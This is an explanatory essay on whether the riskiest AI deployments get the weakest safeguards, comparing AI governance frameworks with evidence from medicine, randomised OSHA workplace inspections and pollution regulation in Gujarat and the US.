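# Do the riskiest AI deployments get the weakest safeguards?

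## The question and what would count as an answer

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence have safeguards such as testing systems before release, training them to refuse dangerous requests, restricting what they can access, and having people check their outputs. Some uses of AI could do far more harm than others. The question is whether the more dangerous uses get more of this protection, about the same, or less.

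In one imagined deployment, office staff use a chatbot to draft emails, and a person reads each draft before sending it. A bad email causes some embarrassment and perhaps loses a customer. In a second imagined deployment, a hospital gives an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software, write access to patient records. The agent updates medication lists, merges duplicate files and enters test results. A wrong entry in an allergy field can kill someone, and the agent could repeat the error across thousands of records before anybody looked.

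Most people would want the hospital agent to have more protection. Finding out whether it does is harder, because it requires estimating how much harm each system would do without safeguards and how much of that harm its safeguards prevent. Counting safeguards is not enough. The hospital may have six and the office two, but if one of the six is a nurse who must approve 400 changes in a shift, that nurse will probably approve most of them without checking carefully. Accident records can also mislead, because a dangerous system under tight control and a harmless one under no control may both have no recorded accidents.

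### Risk, safeguards and coverage

A deployment is the combination of an AI system, the use it is put to, the people using it, and the actions it can take. The email chatbot and the hospital agent would be two deployments even if they ran on the same underlying model.

*Inherent risk* is the expected harm from a deployment without safeguards, calculated as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. *Residual risk* is the expected harm with the safeguards working. A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, including access limits, monitoring, a patient's right of appeal and outside inspections. *Coverage* is the share of a deployment's inherent risk that its safeguards remove, from 0 to 1. Hardly anyone can measure coverage directly, so where only a checklist exists, the share of required safeguards in place has to serve as a stand-in.

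The *risk gradient* is how coverage changes as inherent risk rises. If the gradient is positive, riskier deployments have higher coverage. If it is flat, coverage doesn't vary with risk, as would happen if a company ran identical checks on every customer's use of its model. If it is negative, riskier deployments have lower coverage, which is the inverse pattern. Comparing two deployments can suggest a gradient, but showing one requires many deployments, ranging from low risk to high.

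A flat gradient still leaves more risk in the riskier deployments. Suppose the email chatbot's inherent risk is 10 units of harm a year and the hospital agent's is 1,000. If both have coverage of 0.5, the chatbot is left with 5 units and the hospital agent with 500.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who worry about badly guarded AI may mean that safeguards are too weak everywhere, that the riskiest deployments have safeguards too weak for their risk, or that the riskiest deployments have weaker safeguards than safer ones. The same invented numbers show how much these claims differ.

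| Claim | Email chatbot (inherent risk 10) | Hospital agent (inherent risk 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak everywhere | coverage 0.2, leaving 8 | coverage 0.2, leaving 800 |
| Too little for the risk | coverage 0.5, leaving 5 | coverage 0.9, leaving 100 |
| Less than safer deployments | coverage 0.5, leaving 5 | coverage 0.3, leaving 700 |

Only the bottom row shows the inverse pattern. In the middle row, the hospital agent is much better protected than the chatbot but still leaves twenty times as much harm. Its coverage would have to reach 0.995 to reduce that harm to the chatbot's 5 units. A deployment can therefore have the most safeguards and still not have enough, but judging what is enough requires a view on how much residual risk is tolerable.

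Showing an inverse pattern requires comparing the safeguards on dangerous and harmless uses of AI, but it doesn't require any such view. Evidence that a dangerous use has poor safeguards doesn't show that harmless uses have better ones, so a critic has to examine both. An inverse pattern also isn't always alarming. If coverage were 0.9999 for the chatbot and 0.999 for the hospital agent, the gradient would be negative, but only one unit of harm would remain at the hospital.

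### What official policy promises

In principle, protection should rise with risk. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets as an attempt to match duties to danger. The Act sets no mandatory duties for spam filters and video games. Users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. High-risk uses, such as medical devices, power grids, hiring and credit scoring, require risk management, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Act bans uses in the highest tier, such as social scoring by governments.

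Safeguards must also increase with risk within the high-risk tier. Article 14(3) requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Teichmann suggests that a system for triaging emergency patients might need people who can intervene in real time, while periodic audits and an override might be enough for one that screens CVs. Article 9(5) goes further by requiring providers to reduce residual risk to a level judged acceptable. But Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical threshold for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. An outsider can check fairly easily that duties increase from tier to tier, but it is much harder to check that they increase enough.

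The US government made a similar promise about its own use of AI. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, reminded federal agencies that risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". The memorandum has one main dividing line. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Vought listed fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and patient diagnosis and treatment are among them. A high-impact use requires at least the following:

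- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for operators
- human oversight
- a route of appeal for people affected
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Under Vought's definition, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The label is therefore a judgement of inherent risk. This is sensible, because if it depended on residual risk, an agency could avoid the required safeguards by claiming it already had safeguards in place. The weakness is that the definition sets only one threshold. Every use above it faces the same minimum list of safeguards, and any further protection depends on how agencies apply the word "proportionate".

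Companies that build the most capable models have made their own version of the promise in frontier AI safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, compared the twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Under a capability threshold, the company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and is supposed to strengthen its safeguards if the model has it. OpenAI's "High" threshold calls for safeguards before release, and its "Critical" threshold calls for them while the model is still in development. Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on inherent risk, setting them at the capabilities that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

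These rules apply to models, though, not to deployments. If the email chatbot and the hospital agent ran on the same model, they would share one set of test results and one tier. A lost allergy note would not raise that tier, because most of the frameworks deal with catastrophes: weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond control. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still give the hospital agent less protection than the chatbot.

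In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored what the same twelve companies promise in their frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the scores are low partly because companies had not adopted what their competitors had already written down.

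No company had shown that its pairs of capability thresholds and safeguards keep residual risk below a stated tolerance. This criterion matters most for a risk gradient, and the marks on it were especially poor. Google DeepMind got the best mark, 50%, for explaining some of its reasoning about security, and nine of the twelve companies got 10% or less. None expressed its risk tolerance as severity combined with probability, or set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse.

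Some of the frameworks were also vaguer about their higher tiers. Anthropic set out its safeguards in detail for one tier, described those for the next tier mostly as outcomes to achieve, and gave no deployment standard for the tier above that. OpenAI detailed its security measures for "High" models but not for "Critical" ones. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, specified deployment measures for three of its four levels but not the fourth. The top tiers largely concerned models that did not exist when the companies wrote these versions, so it would be premature at least to conclude from this vagueness that riskier deployments get weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues still think companies should specify safeguards in advance, because capabilities can develop faster than protections.

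The researchers acknowledge that their scores have limits. They graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public record of a model's testing, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria check whether a process is present, so a badly designed process can score well. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had scored. The low marks do show that an outsider reading these documents could not verify that safeguards keep pace with risk. Even Anthropic's promise to strengthen safeguards as risk rose was conditional, since the company reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if a competitor developed equally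 dangerous models without them.

### The inverse care law

The best-known claim that protection is weakest where need is greatest comes from medicine. *The Inverse Care Law* (Tudor Hart, 1971), written by a general practitioner in a Welsh mining village, argued that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most, and that the mismatch is worst where market forces are least restrained. Doctors, researchers and politicians were still quoting the law more than 45 years later, according to the obituary *Julian Tudor Hart* (Warren, 2018). If need corresponds to inherent risk and care to coverage, the law describes a negative gradient. Tudor Hart also wrote that a just distribution of care would run parallel to differences in illness, "or at least" be uniform.

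Tudor Hart cited death rates in the valleys of Glamorgan and Monmouthshire, which were 128% of the rate for England and Wales in 1934 and 131% in 1968. Between 1961 and 1967, the share of people in England and Wales who lived in areas short of doctors doubled from 17% to 34%. Doctors with a choice of where to work tended to choose middle-class districts. Tudor Hart admitted that the general claim was hard to prove from statistics, and Rein pointed out that poorer people in Britain saw doctors *more* often. Tudor Hart answered that visits are a poor measure of care. He thought that working-class consultations before retirement age involved more administration and less medicine. Counting safeguards to measure coverage raises the same problem as counting visits to measure care.

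*The inverse care law re-examined* (Asaria, 2021) later distinguished two patterns. The inverse care law still holds in almost all low- and middle-income countries, where disadvantaged people get less care despite needing more. High-income countries instead have a "disproportionate care law", under which disadvantaged people get more care, but it is worse and too little for their extra needs. Similarly, riskier AI deployments could have weaker safeguards than safer ones, or they could have stronger safeguards that are still too weak for the risk.

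Even within Britain, the answer depends on what researchers measure. The gradient looks negative when they count staff. Blane, Lunan and Mercer (2025), in *Can we tackle the inverse care law in general practice?*, report fewer doctors and nurses in the most deprived parts of Scotland. Funding results also depend on the level of detail. Earlier studies of practice funding in England and Scotland sorted practices into five or ten broad groups and found a flat gradient. Currie, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the equity of distribution of general medical services funding allocations*, analysed 384 Welsh practices individually and found a slightly negative one. Funding per patient was about 1% lower for each additional 10% of a practice's patients who lived in the most deprived areas. They suspect that the broad groups in the earlier studies may have hidden a similar gap.

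Who gets counted can matter just as much. Doran, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in the quality of care for long-term conditions in England*, used the records of 607,126 patients to study a scheme that pays practices for meeting standards of care. Practices may exclude patients if they judge a standard unsuitable for them, for example because of frailty. Among the remaining patients, those from the most and least deprived areas got recommended care at nearly the same rate, and the difference of 0.1 percentage points could easily be chance. When Doran and colleagues put the excluded patients back in, the rate was 1.4 points lower in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived, partly because practices had excluded a larger share of patients from the most deprived areas.

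## Workplace safety inspections in the United States

Studies of the inverse care law compare places that differ in many ways besides the care they offer. Workplace inspections in the United States allow a firmer test of whether more dangerous places get more protection, because for years a federal agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules, such as requirements for guards on machinery and limits on exposure to hazardous chemicals. It does this directly in 29 states and supervises state agencies in the rest. Together they oversee about 8 million workplaces and have the staff to visit fewer than 1% of them a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Inspectors have since become scarcer, with 1,651 for 12 million workplaces in fiscal year 2025,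 according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. At that staffing level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each of its workplaces once, compared with 84 years in 1991.

OSHA plans some inspections in advance and makes others in response to accidents, complaints or referrals. In fiscal year 2015, federal inspectors made 16,527 planned visits and 19,293 responsive ones, including 9,037 prompted by employee complaints, according to *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017).

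### A lottery among high-injury workplaces

Before 1999, OSHA aimed its planned inspections at industries with high injury rates. Inspectors often found that workplaces in these industries were fairly safe. OSHA then began to collect injury figures from individual workplaces, surveying 60,000 to 80,000 a year. Most had at least 40 employees, and all were in hazardous industries other than construction. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme used these figures to decide where to send inspectors.

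Each year OSHA put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. It counted injuries that led to time off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 such injuries per 100 full-time workers, and those on the secondary list averaged 7.0. The average across private employers was 2.3.

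OSHA's 81 area offices then worked through the lists for their own regions. If an office could not inspect every workplace on its primary list, it entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many workplaces at random. An office moved on to its secondary list only after attempting every inspection on the primary one. OSHA used the lottery to allocate limited inspections, but it also created an experiment, because only chance determined which workplaces on a list were drawn.

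The effect of an inspection is hard to measure unless workplaces are chosen by lottery. Inspectors go to dangerous places, so comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because injury rates usually fall after a very bad year. Li and Singleton found that workplaces above the cutoff for the primary list averaged 19.1 injuries per 100 workers in the year that put them there and 9.5 four years later, though fewer than a third of them had received a planned inspection in between.

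Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lottery to avoid both problems. They studied 16,141 workplace entries in draws between 2001 and 2010, of which the software picked 6,977. An inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those causing at least some time off work) over five years, a fall of 9%. They valued the benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times what the visit cost OSHA. That comparison omits employers' spending on fixing hazards, which Li and Singleton think may be substantial.

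The draw did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Within four years of the listing year, 78% of the workplaces that the software picked had received an inspection under the programme, but so had 28% of those it passed over. Being picked lowered serious injuries by about 3.5%. Johnson and colleagues arrived at the 9% figure by using the inspection rates in both groups to estimate the effect of an inspection itself.

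Arnold Ventures, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, gave a more cautious account of the same research, which it had helped to fund. Using the researchers' pre-specified analysis, it reported 4% fewer injuries at workplaces that inspectors visited, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures called the evidence "highly suggestive" but not yet strong. Its estimate is deliberately low because it ignores inspections in the comparison group. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

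### Why the estimates differ

The same three researchers had already studied inspections in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

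California selected workplaces for inspection at random, but the study's comparison was not fully random. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the selection pool, so they matched each inspected firm to an uninspected one in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason. The study does have an advantage over the federal research because its injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, while the federal figures came from employers' reports to the agency that might inspect them.

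Li and Singleton studied the federal programme by comparing workplaces just above the primary list's cutoff with workplaces just below it. A workplace with 15.1 injuries per 100 workers is probably much like one with 14.9, but if the cutoff was 15, only the first went on the primary list. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by about 23 percentage points. Li and Singleton divided the fall in injuries at the cutoff by this rise in inspections, and estimated that an inspection lowered the injury rate by about 20% in the following year.

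| Study | Comparison | Injuries measured | Fall after an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Inspected California firms and matched firms | Workers' compensation claims | 9.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues, lottery | Workplaces picked and passed over | Time off work, over five years | 9% |
| Johnson and colleagues, cutoff | Just above and just below the cutoff | Time off work, in the following year | 21.7% |
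| Li and Singleton | Just above and just below the cutoff | Time off work, restricted duties or transfer, in the following year | About 20% |

The two cutoff estimates for the federal programme agree closely, so the gap comes mainly from the method and not from the researchers. One likely reason is that the cutoff estimates cover a single year. If the benefit fades, an average over five years will be smaller than the first-year effect. Li and Singleton found no effect one or two years later, although their estimates for those years were imprecise. The cutoff method also measures the effect only on workplaces near the cutoff, which may respond more than others.

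Record matching may have inflated Li and Singleton's figure as well. They linked injury reports to inspection records by name and address, and estimated that they found only about 83% of the inspections. Correcting for the missing ones would reduce the estimated effect from 20% to about 17%. Despite these differences, inspections at high-injury workplaces seem to reduce injuries, at least for a while.

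### Most injuries or most preventable injuries

OSHA chose workplaces by their injury rate in a single year, two years before the inspection. Johnson and colleagues estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved if OSHA had chosen differently from its lists. Conversable Economist quotes their results for three other rules:

- Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme.
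- Choosing those with the most *predicted* injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many.
- Choosing those where an inspection was predicted to prevent the most injuries would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

The last two rules can lead an inspector to different workplaces. Suppose a meat-packing plant can be expected to have 20 serious injuries a year, mostly strains that no OSHA standard addresses, and an inspection would prevent one of them. A metal workshop can be expected to have 10, mostly from unguarded machines, and an inspection would prevent three. The plant is more dangerous, but inspecting the workshop would prevent more injuries.

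To predict injuries, Johnson and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on workplaces that the lottery had passed over. They trained a second model to find the kinds of workplace where injuries differed most between those the lottery picked and those it didn't. The models used information such as industry, size, location, past injuries and earlier inspections. The researchers trained both on a random half of the lottery sample and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. Among the workplaces in the test half that each rule would have chosen, they compared injuries at those the lottery had picked with injuries at those it hadn't. The estimated gains therefore rest on injuries that employers reported, and not only on the models' predictions.

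Sending inspectors where the most injuries were expected did nearly as well as sending them where an inspection would prevent the most. The number of injuries an inspection prevents is the number expected multiplied by the share it can prevent. If that share doesn't vary much, the workplaces with the most injuries will also have the most preventable injuries. The share is also much harder to predict than the number of injuries. The injury model explained about two-thirds of the variation between workplaces, and the researchers could check its predictions against what happened. Nobody can observe how many injuries an inspection prevented at a particular workplace, because that would require seeing the same workplace both with and without the inspection.

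In a further check on the lists for 2007 to 2010, choosing by predicted injuries prevented an estimated 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at each chosen workplace, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for choosing by preventable injuries. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that choosing by predicted injuries is better, but it suggests that an inspectorate loses little by concentrating on risk when it can't predict where its visits will prevent the most injuries.

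Even the four-year average, which needs no machine learning, captured most of the gain. Four years of injuries are better evidence of a lasting hazard than a single year's, which can reflect bad luck. Conversable Economist gives the example of a firm that has one bad episode every 20 years and quickly corrects the problem. OSHA might put the firm on the list for that year, but the inspector would arrive after the problem had been fixed.

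Some of the gain probably also came from ranking workplaces by number of injuries instead of injury rate. A workshop with 50 employees and a rate of 12 injuries per 100 employees has six injuries a year, while a factory with 1,000 employees and a rate of 8 has 80. OSHA's programme would have ranked the workshop first, although the factory has far more expected harm and therefore higher inherent risk.

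Johnson and colleagues estimated the benefit of better targeting at up to $850 million over the decade. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, their summary for The Regulatory Review, they equated this with up to 16,000 fewer injured workers. They valued each serious injury at $53,529, which covers medical costs and losses such as lost wages. In their 2019 working paper, they had estimated the benefit at over $1 billion, so the dollar figure is best read as a rough estimate.

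The estimate assumes that a new targeting rule would not change how uninspected workplaces behave. Johnson and colleagues tested this at the cutoff for the primary list, where the chance of inspection jumped by 31 percentage points. Uninspected workplaces just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it. The threat of inspection may have had no effect because employers barely knew about it. OSHA did not tell them they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year. A publicly announced rule might change employers' behaviour more. But under the programme as OSHA ran it, only the workplaces that inspectors visited seem to have benefited, so the choice of workplaces mattered more.

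### What injury records miss

Under all of these alternative rules, OSHA would still choose among workplaces it had already listed. Comparing the rules therefore can't show how much harm inspectors might have prevented at workplaces with low reported injury rates, or at the many small firms that OSHA did not survey.

OSHA is less likely to inspect an employer who records fewer injuries. Adam Finkel, who directed OSHA's health standards programmes from 1995 to 2000, criticised the use of injury rates to choose inspection targets in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*. He wrote that it sent inspectors to many firms that were following all the rules, while missing dangerous firms that reported inaccurately or whose hazards had not yet hurt anyone. OSHA warned users of its *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data* that the workplaces with the highest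 rates were not necessarily the most dangerous.

There is little evidence that employers falsified their figures to stay off the lists. If they had, an unusual number of workplaces would have reported rates just below the cutoffs. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Li and Singleton found such a cluster. Employers had to report before OSHA set that year's cutoffs, so they would have had trouble knowing how low a rate to report. OSHA also audited a random sample of reports and could impose large fines for inaccurate ones.

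But this test can only detect employers who lowered their reported injury rates to just below the cutoff. An employer who routinely failed to record half its injuries could report a rate far below the cutoff and go undetected. Research that Johnson and colleagues review found that small employers are less likely to report injuries to OSHA, and that young workers are less likely to report them to their employers. Employers report amputations fairly accurately but are more likely to misreport carpal tunnel syndrome, hearing loss and other harms that develop slowly.

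Harms that take years to appear may be the largest gap. Finkel put deaths from workplace accidents at more than 4,500 a year, and cited estimates that about 40,000 more workers die early each year from long exposure to toxic substances. If those figures are right, roughly nine in ten work-related deaths come from hazards that a recent injury rate barely reflects. A workplace with few accidents could rank low on OSHA's list even if its air will kill some of its employees decades later.

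Other records might help find such places. Finkel and his colleagues combined OSHA's inspections from 2008 and 2009 with records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces pollution rules. At sites where the EPA had found violations most or all of the time, OSHA's inspectors found conditions that were, on average, more than five times as severe as at sites the EPA had never inspected. The researchers measured severity by OSHA's penalties, which depend on how likely and how serious the potential harm is. Some of the difference may reflect the kind of site, since a chemical plant has more pollution rules to break than an office and more ways to injure people.

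OSHA has since tried to catch employers whose injury figures look too good. Under rules it issued in 2025, it can select workplaces for inspection if their injury rates are high, rising or far below their industry's average, or if they failed to report. The programme is now small, with 652 inspections from April 2023 to December 2024 by the law firm Ogletree's count. These inspections found violations more often than OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction.

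### Who complains

Complaints could correct for bad records, since workers often know about hazards that their employer has not written down. Complaints also prompt more inspections than accidents do. But they direct inspectors to the more dangerous workplaces only if workers there complain more.

*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared complaints with underlying conditions across industries, under both the federal wage law and the workplace safety law. Complaint rates varied widely, but conditions explained only a small part of complaint activity, so a high complaint rate was not a reliable sign that an industry broke the rules most. This weak relationship does not show that workers in the worst industries complained least.

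One explanation for the weak link, from the economist David Weil, is that a worker who gets a hazard fixed makes the workplace safer for everyone but bears the risk of retaliation alone. The Regulatory Review reports that more than 22% of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions for fear of retaliation. People who can't easily find another job have more to lose from retaliation and may have less power to refuse dangerous work.

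More recent evidence shows that few violations are reported to the government. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed workers in shops and food service, and 38% had experienced violations of labour standards, such as unpaid overtime. About a quarter of those workers complained, mostly to their managers, and only 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. Workers with a union were about eight times as likely to complain to the government. These violations concerned pay and similar standards, so the exact figures may not apply to physical dangers. But if unions have a similar effect on safety complaints, OSHA could give a unionised workplace much more attention than an equally dangerous one without a union.

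Complaints do lead inspectors to real hazards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004) that half of the worksites inspected after complaints had serious violations, which carry a substantial probability of injury or death. If that record is typical, following complaints is better than choosing worksites at random. But it can't find hazards at workplaces where no one complains.

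### Whether inspections ran against risk

OSHA's planned inspections mostly followed reported risk. In the 29 states under its direct control, its inspection lists for 2001 to 2010 contain about 34,000 primary entries and 58,000 secondary ones, counting a workplace each time it appeared. Johnson and colleagues' figures imply that OSHA assigned 61% of the primary entries, which had higher reported risk, to inspection, compared with 13% of the secondary ones.

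Inspections matched risk much less closely in the details. The lottery gave every workplace on an office's list the same chance, whether it had 15 injuries per 100 workers or 40. Less dangerous workplaces in one region were sometimes assigned to inspection ahead of more dangerous ones in another, because offices that finished their primary lists moved on to secondary lists of less dangerous workplaces while other offices still had primary lists to finish. Over the decade, OSHA assigned 7,455 secondary entries to inspection and left 13,314 primary entries unassigned.

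The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that inspections track risk poorly, but not that the most dangerous workplaces are inspected least. That could still be true for hazards that OSHA's data don't capture, particularly if the employers with the most dangerous workplaces are also the ones who hide injuries and frighten workers out of complaining. Testing this would require an independent measure of danger at both inspected and uninspected workplaces, which none of these studies had.

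Inspections that cut injuries by 9% would lower the primary list's average injury rate from 12.8 to 11.6, which is still about five times the average for private employers.

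## Pollution inspections and monitors

Injury figures come from employers, so it is hard to tell whether inspectors are missing the most dangerous workplaces. Pollution is easier to check independently. Researchers can take their own samples of a factory's wastewater or chimney gases, and satellites can measure the air in places and on days that ground monitors miss. Economists have used such measurements to compare where regulators look with where the pollution is.

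### Inspectors' own choice of plants

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has strict pollution limits, and its Pollution Control Board can close a plant that breaks them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test whether more inspections would reduce pollution. They chose half of 960 plants by lottery for extra inspections, which roughly doubled the inspection rate at those plants. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from those plants.

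The extra inspections had little effect on compliance. When survey teams later took their own readings, about 61% of the readings at comparison plants were within the legal limits. Extra inspections raised that share by less than four percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random visits had gone to the wrong plants, because those visits found fewer extreme violators than the ones the board chose itself.

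An inspection cuts pollution only if it has consequences. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes a plant that the board inspected in September 2008. In January 2009 the board ordered the plant to close, and about two weeks later the plant installed pollution controls. After two more inspections, the board ordered closure again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board lifted the order in June. An inspection of a plant slightly over the limit was much less likely to lead to such orders, since the board kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

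Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to fit a mathematical model of how the board picked plants and how plants responded. They estimated that inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Half of the plants got fewer than one visit a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The threefold figure comes from a simulation, but it is consistent with the poor results of random visits in the real experiment.

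The board did this well with very little information. In the model, the differences in pollution between plants that the board could see had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.11, and those it could not see had one of 0.87. The squares of these figures imply that the board could see less than 2% of the total variation, leaving aside differences linked to region and a few other recorded characteristics.

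The survey teams' readings allowed a more direct test because the researchers never gave them to the board. Over the next year, plants that the teams had found polluting at five or more times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limits, compared with an average of 1.4 inspections. This held even after the researchers allowed for the board's own recent readings, so inspectors must have known something those readings didn't show, perhaps from complaints or from knowing the area. Still, inspections increased much less than pollution, which was at least five times as high at these plants. Inspections rose only gently with actual pollution, although they rose steeply with the pollution the board expected.

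Concentrating inspections on a few suspects can therefore be a sign that the regulator knows little. Duflo and colleagues simulated the best strategy for a regulator that could see 15%, 30% or 60% of the variation in pollution. With the least information, the best strategy was to concentrate visits on the few plants that looked very dirty. A better-informed regulator did better by spreading its visits, because it could also find moderately dirty plants that would clean up cheaply. An outsider who saw only how unevenly the visits were distributed might wrongly conclude that the regulator knew exactly where the danger was.

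### Learning from past violations

Regulators already have a plant's record of violations, and in the United States the EPA uses it to enforce air pollution rules. A plant that keeps breaking them can become a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. Because treatment is milder at first, a plant has time to fix a problem and an incentive to do so before the treatment gets harsher.

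*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what would happen if the EPA stopped escalating. In its model, each plant decides when to invest in pollution controls by weighing the cost against the fines and scrutiny it expects. Without escalation, the damage from pollution would rise by 164% if fines stayed at the same level. Keeping the damage constant would require 519% more in fines.

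These figures depend on the model being right about how plants decide, since nobody turned escalation off and measured the result. The reasoning behind them is plausible, though. A single violation may be an accident, and heavy fines for accidents cost a lot and deter little. Repeated violations, like several years of high injuries, point to a lasting problem. But escalation can start only after somebody detects a violation, so a plant that nobody inspects keeps a clean record however much it pollutes.

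Records can also help regulators find violators they have not yet caught. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, trained a model to predict which facilities would fail an inspection under US water-pollution rules. If inspectors had visited the facilities with the highest predicted chance of failure, they could have expected to find more than seven times as many violations as they did.

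That figure is calculated as if inspectors could ignore low-risk facilities and work in any state. In practice, states have their own inspection budgets, and operators who know their facility will never be inspected have less reason to obey the rules. When Hino and colleagues kept state budgets as they were and gave every facility some chance of inspection, the gain fell from sevenfold to about double. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes this as doubling the violations found across more than 300,000 facilities without extra inspections. It also notes that environmental regulators have been slow to adopt such tools.

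A doubling would still be a large gain, and it suggests that existing inspections missed many violations that records could have predicted. It is less clear how much *harm* they missed. Suppose one factory has a 90% chance of failing an inspection because its wastewater is slightly too warm, and another has a 10% chance of failing because it is leaking poison into a river. A model that predicts failures would rank the first factory higher for inspection, although the second may have far higher inherent risk. SIEPR suggests combining predictions with local knowledge about which violations matter most. Another problem is that the model is trained on facilities that inspectors chose to visit, so its predictions may be least reliable for the kinds they rarely visit.

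### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Regulators can also get information by requiring firms to hire outside auditors. Gujarat has done this since 1996, when its High Court ordered yearly audits for plants with high potential to pollute. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the board.

The scheme had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for false reports and could close a plant that submitted no report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

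Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who studied Gujarat's inspections, also ran an experiment on these audits, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They first found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

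The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the board changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
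- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Toward the end of the second year, engineers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, which are fine solids in chimney gases, but the engineers found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings, but few of the engineers', were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

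| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors | Engineers' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

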